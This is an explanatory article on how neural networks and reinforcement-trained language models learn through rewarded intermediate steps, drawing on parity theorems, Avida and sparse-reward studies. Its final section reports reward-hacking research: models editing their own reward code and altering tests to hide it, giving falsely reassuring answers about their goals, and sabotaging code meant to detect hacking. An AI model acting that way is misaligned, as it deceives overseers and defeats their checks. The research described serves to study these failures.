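With the bare product, a guess that contains two of the three right inputs does no better than one that contains none. With the staircase, x₁ stands out among the single inputs. A learner can then pair x₁ with each of the other inputs, and x₁x₂ stands out among those pairs. With 30 inputs, this takes at most 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 tests, whereas the bare product could be any of 4,060 triples. For a product of ten inputs, the staircase takes at most 255 tests, whereas the bare product could be any of about 30 million combinations.

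The training error follows the same pattern. A network usually learns by reducing the average squared difference between its prediction and the label. On the staircase, always predicting 0 gives an error of 3. Learning x₁ lowers the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding the last term lowers it to 0, so each term is a rewarded intermediate step. On the bare product, the error starts at 1, and predicting c·x₁ raises it to 1 + c².

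A network doesn't test guesses one at a time, but its weights respond in the same order. Consider a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a curved function. The push on its weight for x₂ is proportional to the average of label × s × x₂, where s is the neuron's sensitivity to a small change in its total. If all the weights are zero, s is a constant, and on the staircase only the weight for x₁ moves. Once it has moved, s depends on x₁ and has the form α + βx₁. The push on the weight for x₂ is now the average of

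(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃)(α + βx₁)x₂,

which is β, so that weight starts to move as well. With the bare product, the same calculation gives the average of αx₁x₃ + βx₃, which is 0. Even if someone set the weight for x₁ by hand, the neuron would get no push towards x₂.

### The staircase theorems

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a standard five-layer network with 30 inputs on both kinds of target. The network learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, with the shorter terms learned before the longer ones. It made no real progress when trained on only the product of the same ten inputs.

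They also proved that a network can learn any staircase function in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs and terms. They define a staircase function as one in which every term with two or more inputs contains another term with exactly one input fewer. The proof assumes uniformly random inputs and a less ordinary network than the one in the experiment, with sparse, random connections and neurons that square their totals. Training adjusts one neuron at a time, layer by layer.

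*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares how ordinary two-layer networks learn the two functions in the table. It assumes a very wide network, fresh random examples at every step, steps small enough for training to follow a smooth curve, and a number of relevant inputs that stays fixed as d grows. Under these conditions, the network can learn the three-step staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn the bare product from that many. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features need on the order of d³ examples for either function, so the staircase helps only a learner that can build new features from old ones.

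The 2022 theorem covers more than simple chains, requiring only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets this condition without any products of two or three inputs, much as one Avida lineage reached EQU without ever performing XOR. The condition is necessary and almost always sufficient. An exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if x₁ swaps places with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, so the network cannot learn which of x₃ and x₄ is multiplied by x₁. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem.

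In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) study what happens when some steps are missing. They define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that the network must pick up at once, with the terms in the most favourable order. They conjecture that learning a function with a leap of L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d if L is 1. The last column below leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

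| Target | Leap | Steps grow as | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d | 100 |

As with the hypothetical feature that needed five parts, the largest leap accounts for almost all the time, and a single well-placed intermediate step can remove most of that time. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with bell-curve inputs and a modified training procedure. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network on a function with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Its error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term.

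*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) extended the idea to functions whose terms combine a few earlier terms instead of adding one input. One example contains products of 2, 4, 8 and more inputs, each made by multiplying two products from the level below. With 1,024 inputs, it takes ten levels to reach the product of them all. The paper proves that a network with about as many layers as levels can learn such functions efficiently, again when trained layer by layer. Despite the simpler parts in this example, networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the number of inputs grows cannot even approximate it, provided that they meet some conditions on weights and smoothness.

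### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already derived a similar limit for natural selection in *Evolvability* (2009). In the model, an organism responds to many conditions, such as which proteins are present in a cell. Each combination of conditions has a best response, and together these responses make up an ideal function. The organism's performance is the correlation between its own function and the ideal one. In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of situations. A mutant that performs measurably better takes over. If none does, one that performs about equally well takes over instead.

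Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance from any starting point, and the population size and number of generations it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of conditions. He proved that functions of the form "respond only if all of these conditions hold" are evolvable when the conditions are uniformly random. Parity functions are not evolvable under any genetic code.

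Suppose only two conditions, x₁ and x₄, are relevant, and the ideal response is +1 only when both are +1. An organism that always responds +1 has a performance of −0.5, one that follows x₁ alone has 0.5, and one that requires both has 1. If the ideal response is instead the product x₁x₄, the first two organisms both have a performance of 0, so selection does not favor the one that follows x₁, even though x₁ is one of the two relevant conditions.

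Valiant explains complex organisms as the result of evolution toward a series of targets. Simple functions evolve first, and later ones use their outputs as inputs. This can build circuits of any complexity "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". The theory doesn't cover whether such a series exists in nature. Valiant accepts that parity functions may look biologically unnatural, but says the theory predicts this.

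The theorem does not directly explain why the EQU-only populations in Avida failed. It concerns parities of any number of inputs, whereas EQU has two. The difficulty in Avida was assembling the instructions. The model also excludes mutations that clearly reduce performance, but some Avida lineages needed such mutations.

### Progress that the error does not show

Neural networks can learn a function that is a product of a few inputs, with no simpler terms. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested products of two, three and four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30 in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. All 15 of their main network designs learned every product within 100,000 training steps, though for some combinations of design and task only a fifth of the runs succeeded. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of the total number of inputs, and the exponent was larger for products of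 more inputs.

This is possible because each neuron normally starts with some weight on every input, so its sensitivity already depends slightly on many combinations of inputs. When the target is a product of k inputs, the gradient for a relevant weight depends on how strongly the combination of the other k − 1 inputs affects that sensitivity. The gradient for an irrelevant weight depends on a combination of k + 1 inputs, which has a weaker effect.

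Barak and colleagues calculate this for a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. With 31 inputs and a product of four of them, their formula gives an average push of about 0.0025 on each of the four relevant weights and 0.0003 on the rest. Each example contributes −1, 0 or +1, so reducing the random error in the average to 0.0025 takes about 80,000 examples. For a product of k inputs, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the total number of inputs to the power k − 1.

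In most designs, the error stayed near 50%, the level of pure guessing, for a long time and then fell suddenly. Several observations count against the explanation that the network was searching at random until it happened to find the solution. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. If the search were random, wider networks would make more guesses at once, but they did not learn proportionally faster. While the error was flat, the largest change in any weight kept growing, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on random labels.

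A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed shows how this happens. To learn a product of three inputs, it divides all the inputs into three groups, each containing one relevant input, and multiplies the groups' weighted sums. On average, training increases each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two and leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. If every weight starts at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t), with time t scaled so that w becomes infinite at t = 1. The next table applies this to groups of 10,000 inputs, where the irrelevant inputs in each group add a random total of typical size 100. This obscures the relevant input until w is also around 100.

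| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 0.1% |

After 90% of the training time, the relevant weights are ten times as large as the others, but the error has fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. That drop is too small to detect with the 8,192 test examples Barak and colleagues used, which give a sampling error of about 0.55 points. They proved that, for products of three or more inputs, the share of time this network spends at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

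A network can therefore keep partial progress while its score stays flat. The error rate depends only on whether the final answers are right, and they remain almost random until all the relevant weights are large. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, following a slope that can point the right way long before the answers improve. Each adjustment remains and makes the next one larger. By contrast, in the populations rewarded only for EQU, selection did not preserve half-built functions.

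Training on random labels produces the same flat score, so flatness is not evidence of hidden progress either. Even real progress may be too slow to matter. There are 27,405 ways to choose four inputs out of 30 but about 30 million ways to choose ten, so the success of Barak and colleagues is compatible with the failure on a ten-input product in 2021. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a tree-shaped model has to learn the product of all n inputs. From a half-learned state there is always a path along which the error falls, but moving a small distance r along it lowers the error by at most on the order of r^(n/2). With 20 inputs and r = 0.1, that is about one part in 10 billion.

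### Written-out intermediate steps

A trainer can also show the network the intermediate results instead of adding simpler terms to the target. Language models use a similar method, called chain of thought, when they write out their reasoning before answering. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied this method in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. They split a long product into steps that each multiply two values. For 32 inputs, the first 16 steps multiply the inputs in pairs, the next eight multiply those results in pairs, and so on, for 31 steps in all. Each step has its own correct answer.

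A single update can provably teach the network every step if training includes the correct results of the earlier steps and somewhat more than d² examples. Without these intermediate results, no method that relies on slightly inaccurate slopes can learn a long parity in a comparably small number of updates. The proof of this limit assumes the worst possible inaccuracies, which make learning harder than ordinary random noise would.

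In one experiment, a network had to find the product of 32 out of 64 inputs from 100,000 examples. With training on the final answer alone, the error levelled off almost immediately. When the network was rewarded for the intermediate steps and had to work from its own earlier results, it got better at those steps but never at the final answer, because early mistakes made everything built on them wrong. It succeeded when it received the correct earlier results, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

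Training can later remove the intermediate steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Huang, Zhu and colleagues start with the full tree and blank out one level at a time, so that a layer of the network has to take over each missing level. For 32 inputs this takes five stages, after which the network gives the answer in one pass without writing any steps. They proved that the number of examples needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a similar curriculum that gradually shortens the written steps. A network that answers at once may therefore have depended during training on intermediate steps that no longer appear in its output.

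Both proofs make the task easier by assuming that the trainer knows the right decomposition and by giving the networks a fixed function that turns the sum of two inputs into their product. The networks only have to learn which inputs to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable bound for learning the product of all the inputs with written-out steps, and a much worse one without them. It also notes that the general claim that networks need such steps whenever an answer depends on many inputs jointly is still a conjecture.

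The lower limits are also not absolute. Each example of a parity function is equivalent to a linear equation, so ordinary algebra can find the function from about d examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore interprets the hardness results as evidence of a weak gradient signal, not as an unconditional barrier to training on individual examples. For related functions, *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how reusing examples or changing the loss can overcome the limits that apply to simple correlations, and argues that the learning rate also matters.

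Recent work applies the same ideas to reinforcement learning and to the later stages of a model's training. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses a curriculum that makes each step of the staircase a separate task: the model learns the product of the first relevant inputs, then the product with one more input included, and so on. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps of a parity in one update when reinforcement learning rewards each correct step.

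According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), however, supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning fails when a model has to complete a long chain of such products before it gets any reward, because the chance of producing a whole correct solution is exponentially small. Revealing part of the solution reduces the next step from a product of three unknown inputs to a product of two, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

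## Reinforcement learning on problems a language model never solves

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The reward is usually 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that never solves a problem therefore earns no reward on it, much like the Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU.

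A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, the score of attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

where r is the reward and G is the number of attempts in the group. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for attempts with negative scores. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it scores 1 − 1/16 = 0.94, and each failure scores −0.06. If all 16 fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. (The same happens if all 16 succeed.)

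Suppose a problem needs five skills, and the model applies each one correctly a quarter of the time, independently of the others. Its pass rate is (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁶, or 1.6%. For a problem that needs only one of the skills, that chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%.

| Skills needed | Groups with a success if each skill works 25% of the time | If each works 50% of the time |
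|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 22% | 88% |
| 4 | 6% | 64% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 40% |

Practice on one-skill problems can therefore bring five-skill problems within reach. If it raises each skill from 25% to 50%, the share of five-skill groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 40%. This assumes that the model applies each skill as well in combination as alone, which is often false.

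Groups without a single success are common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that one model failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 competition math problems, or 15%. Some of these failures were probably bad luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

### Partial rewards and easier problems

A trainer can try to create a signal by rewarding partial progress or by adding easier problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared the two approaches on a puzzle about a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each spreading out from a centre. The model is given a list of the links and has to write out the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study never managed this.

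The first experiments used four training methods. One gave only the right-or-wrong reward, two also scored individual steps, and the fourth encouraged varied attempts in the hope that one would succeed. All four worked on a small star with three branches of three points, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. None produced any successes on the large star.

The step scores failed because they also depended on complete successes. One method scores a step by having the model finish the solution three times from just before the step and three times from just after it. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so it is 0 when all six completions fail.

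The other method has a second model finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that could solve about 65% or 85% of the large stars. At least half of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the model being trained still never solved a large star and often filled its replies with repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers were too different from that model; a step from which a capable model can finish may not help a weaker one.

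When half of the training problems were easier stars, with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large stars too, with only the right-or-wrong reward. The 65% helper's training may explain why. It had trained only on the five-by-five stars, so practice on these can raise the pass rate on large stars far above zero before any large star has earned a reward.

The experiment covers one small model and one puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming. Their partial rewards also measured progress only by the chance of solving the whole puzzle. Rewarding something the model can already partly do avoids that problem.

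### Rewarding the tests a program passes

Programming offers such a reward, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. The model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a programming language that Sun and colleagues invented. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain pattern (such as green, green, red, blue, blue) and reject the rest. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

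| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing all tests | No progress |
| For the share of tests passed | Progress for about 100 steps, then a stall with almost no fully correct programs |
| For the share of tests first, then only for passing all | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The partial reward may have stalled because a program can earn much of it without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct.

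But the partial reward did raise the pass rate above zero, and a rate too low to see on a graph can be enough for learning to start. Each training step covered 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, more than half of the steps would contain at least one success. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the pass rate can look flat for a long time and then appear to jump, like the frequency of a rare beneficial mutation as it spreads.

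This sequence of rewards did not work on a harder family of puzzles. The partial reward rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed all its tests.

### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that has learned skills separately will combine them. They took 25 operations on strings of letters, such as removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. A language model with 8 billion parameters first learned each operation from examples of correct reasoning. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. They tested the copies on problems that used operations left out of this second stage.

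| Second stage of training | Accuracy on chains of two | Accuracy on chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of correct solutions to chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised single operations applied them correctly about 90% of the time. If it had been as reliable within a chain, it would have solved about 73% (0.9³) of the chains of three. But it ignored the chain in more than half of its answers, for instance by analysing only one of the operations. Combining operations was a separate skill, which the model learned only when combinations earned a reward. After reinforcement learning on chains of two, it no longer ignored the chain, and it solved about 15% of chains of four.

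The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string operations, without any Countdown puzzles, raised this to 20% when the training used only single operations and to 35% when it also included chains of two.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model from scratch to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned the individual parts of some algebra problems gained nothing from training on chains of three to five parts, unless it had first been given worked examples with two parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string operations. Worked examples of chains raised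 it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

The starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which their model could already solve fairly often given many attempts. The other two experiments started with longer chains, which is a larger leap in the terms of the staircase theorems.

Similar results hold for ordinary mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills but did little for problems that needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) therefore joined pairs of problems, so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On test problems with three parts, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after this training and 40% after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement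 Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combinations can also improve the separate skills, but practice on separate skills does not reliably help with combinations.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the success rate with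 one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning favours solutions the model can already produce, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve.

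Yuan and colleagues reply that training a model on problems it can already solve gives little reward for learning anything new. On their chains of five operations, the model that had practised combinations led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. The lead should have shrunk with more attempts if Yue and colleagues' account were right.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found a similar effect in a small model with fully controlled pretraining. The model first learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer made these steps more reliable and then merged them into valid shortcuts. The trained model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts.

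The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that many experiments stopped after a few hundred steps. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a longer run by Mingjie Liu and others that improved results on puzzles the original model solved poorly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), after accuracy had seemed to level off, 2,000 further steps raised it from 30% to 41%. But when the same study took 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, the model's original version solved all of them within 64 attempts.

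*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate with one attempt kept rising.

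Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an existing ability. The five-skill problem, with its pass rate of 1 in 1,024, would appear unsolvable in 78% of tests with 256 attempts and in 37% of tests with 1,024. Raising each skill's success rate from 25% to 95% would increase the pass rate to 77%. This is sharpening because the model already had every skill, but in practice it is also a new ability because the model almost never solved such problems before. The same ambiguity arises in Avida, where mutation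 produced NOT and NAND without any reward but only selection made them common.

Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than Yue and colleagues' conclusion suggests. It can make a model good at problems the model practically never solved before, mainly by strengthening and combining abilities it already had. These experiments give much less reason to think that reinforcement learning can add a component ability the model lacks.

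### Precursors from human text

The ancestral organism in Avida could only copy itself, so populations had to evolve every precursor of EQU. Language models start reinforcement learning with far more abilities because they have already learned to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human text. That text includes worked solutions, computer programs and people checking their own work for mistakes. Every word of a worked solution provides feedback, so a model can learn parts of a method long before it can carry out the whole.

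*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a model that never solves a problem may therefore have all the ingredients of a solution separately. These include general habits, such as checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. People developed these methods over centuries for their own purposes, and the model gets them without discovering them by trial and error.

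Two experiments show that reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. Yuan and colleagues tested a model that had learned to combine string operations but had never learned the basics of Countdown, and it failed the Countdown puzzles completely. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining and found that reinforcement learning produced shortcuts only if pretraining had already organised the single steps into procedures for it to compress.

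While working on mathematics, Ant Group's model wrote phrases such as "brain fart", which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums in the pretraining text. They also argue, without testing it, that reinforcement learning cannot produce a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from pretraining. This is plausible for basic concepts and techniques, but it should not hold for every method, since some methods are new combinations of old ones.

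Larger models may start with more of these precursors. In the same report, the trillion-parameter model reached 89% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200. But a larger model may learn faster for other reasons.

### Partial credit that leads away from the goal

A reward for getting closer to a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave the classic demonstration in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from the goal. When they scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished, most runs got stuck in dead ends, and only 3 of 40 solved the maze. Novelty search, which ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished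 from where others had finished, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there earned a low score, so selection favoured robots that went elsewhere. The parasites in Avida had a similar effect, because they favoured functions that hosts had not yet used. But novelty search needs a limited space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could earn high scores by wandering into the empty space outside, and few runs succeeded.

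Easier training problems can also teach a language model a method that doesn't work on harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large stars with stars that had only two branches. The model often checked two branches and then gave an answer, which works on those stars but usually fails on a star with ten. When the easier stars instead had branches only two points long, the model learned to look up the answer in the list of links. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

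Precursor tasks of similar difficulty can differ greatly in how well they prepare a model for the target task. Sun and colleagues also tried preparing their model for the tape-pattern puzzles with one of two other puzzle families, which were about equally hard. After practising on one that involved matching more general patterns, the model mastered the target puzzles almost completely. It had little success after practising on the other, which involved reading the tape as a binary number.

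A trainer who doesn't know which easier problems will help can include many kinds. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three kinds of easier star with the large stars, the model learned to solve all four kinds. Variety helped in Avida for a similar reason, because EQU could evolve even when any one simpler function went unrewarded.

### Training on very hard problems in 2026

Tang and colleagues describe how Ant Group made early training easier in several ways for its trillion-parameter model. The model trained on simpler problems for the first 2,800 steps and then moved to harder ones. The limit on the length of its answers began at about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. Tang and colleagues warn that too many easy problems waste computation and stall learning, so the difficulty has to rise as the model improves.

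*Frontier Learning* (2026) automates this by choosing problems at the edge of what the model can currently do. Over 200 steps, the gains were mostly on easy and medium problems, and the hardest ones improved about as much as with other methods. In a 500-step run on one task, the model gradually improved on harder problems too.

For problems the model still can't solve, researchers can take intermediate steps from a known solution. *POPE* (2026) shows the model the opening of a correct solution and asks it to continue, so that some attempts succeed. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead rewards the model for reaching intermediate points in a reference solution. The paper tests this on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 0.4% of the time with 8,000 tokens and never with 4,000. Training at 4,000 tokens, where all the reward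 came from intermediate points, worked at least as well as training at 8,000, and better than the method in *POPE*.

Both methods require that a person or another model has already solved the problem. In the second study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference solutions. If nobody has solved a problem, these methods can help only indirectly, through skills the model learns elsewhere.

Some problems stay unsolved after training even when models improve on others of similar difficulty. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested models on 156 chip-design problems before and after reinforcement learning. The largest gains were on problems with an initial pass rate below 20%, but the pass rate on ten problems stayed at zero. Many of these required reasoning about how a circuit behaves over several time steps, and much stronger models also struggled with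 them.

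## Exploits learned through smaller exploits

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal in a way its designers didn't intend. Many hacks are simple enough to find by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots. In one, evolving programs earned points for matching the contents of target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and its competitors perfect marks. Deleting files takes very little code, so this exploit could evolve without an earlier one to build on. An exploit with several parts should be much harder to find if none of the parts earns a reward by itself, as EQU was in the populations rewarded only for EQU.

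Avida organisms evolved a more elaborate exploit. Ofria wanted to stop a population from improving its rate of replication, so he had Avida test every new mutant in a separate environment and remove it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose because the test always supplied the same input numbers and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but the organisms continued to improve by performing useful functions only some of the time. One that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster in the main population. Ofria succeeded by tracking replication in the main population and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

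Lehman and colleagues do not list the mutations involved, but the second version of the test clearly rewarded intermediate steps. An organism that performs the function 90% of the time passes one test in ten, and one that performs it 80% of the time passes two in ten. Hiding an improvement slightly better was therefore useful at every stage, because the test removed only the improvements it detected.

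### From flattery to altering the reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) ran the first direct test of this idea on language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They suspected that the worst forms of reward hacking are too complex for a model to discover by trial and error, and asked whether easier forms could lead to them. Their model went through a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct:

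1. agreeing with a user's political views
2. praising a user's poor work
3. marking an unfinished checklist as complete

In a final environment, the model could edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward. Denison and colleagues never trained the model in this environment and only measured what it did there.

| Earlier training | Attempts | Altered the reward | Also altered tests to hide the change |
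|---|---|---|---|
| None of the sequence | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole sequence | 32,768 | 45 | 7 |

The rate after the whole sequence was 0.14%. The other model never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its rate is below about 0.003% at 95% confidence, and the sequence made tampering at least 40 times as common. A rate of 0.14% could be enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. The tape-sorting puzzles used 768 attempts per training step. With that many attempts, a hack with a rate of 0.14% would appear about once per step, while one with a rate of 0.003% would appear about once in 43 steps.

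The step from editing the checklist to editing the reward code was fairly small, since both meant changing a file to get a better score. Training on the early environments also increased misconduct in the later ones, so the stages built on one another.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to exploit the early environments. This made tampering less common, but the model still sometimes tampered even after flattery was no longer rewarded. Adding ordinary training in harmless behaviour to the sequence did not prevent tampering either.

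The model in this experiment is now several generations old, and the researchers deliberately designed the environments as a series of gradual steps. Later studies used more realistic programming tasks and examined what else a model learns when it learns to hack them.

### Hacks that a model has read about

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used coding tasks from the company's own training with a known weakness that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. They also told the model about the hacks, either by continuing its pretraining on text that included synthetic documents describing them or by describing them in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks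 without such help.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing the tests. When reward hacking became frequent, other misconduct also rose sharply, although training had not rewarded it. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned in about half of its responses about giving a falsely reassuring answer. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users.

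Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the hacking. The second was to make safety training more varied, because after training on ordinary conversations alone, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked in almost every attempt, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

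Inoculation prompting permits the hack, so hacking no longer counts as cheating. Its success suggests that the wider misconduct came from the model's association of hacking with cheating. In human text, people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, so learning to cheat against instructions may strengthen a whole pattern of behaviour, much as a useful mutation in Avida could carry harmful ones along in the same genome.

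*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model was trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and a hack would pass. Misconduct rose as hacking did, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting also worked in this setup.

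They then tried to make hacking harmless by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as acceptable. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate, but reinforcement learning still made it misbehave. Its overall misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models trained without the documents. The documents also acted as a precursor to hacking, which the model now learned sooner, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 training steps.

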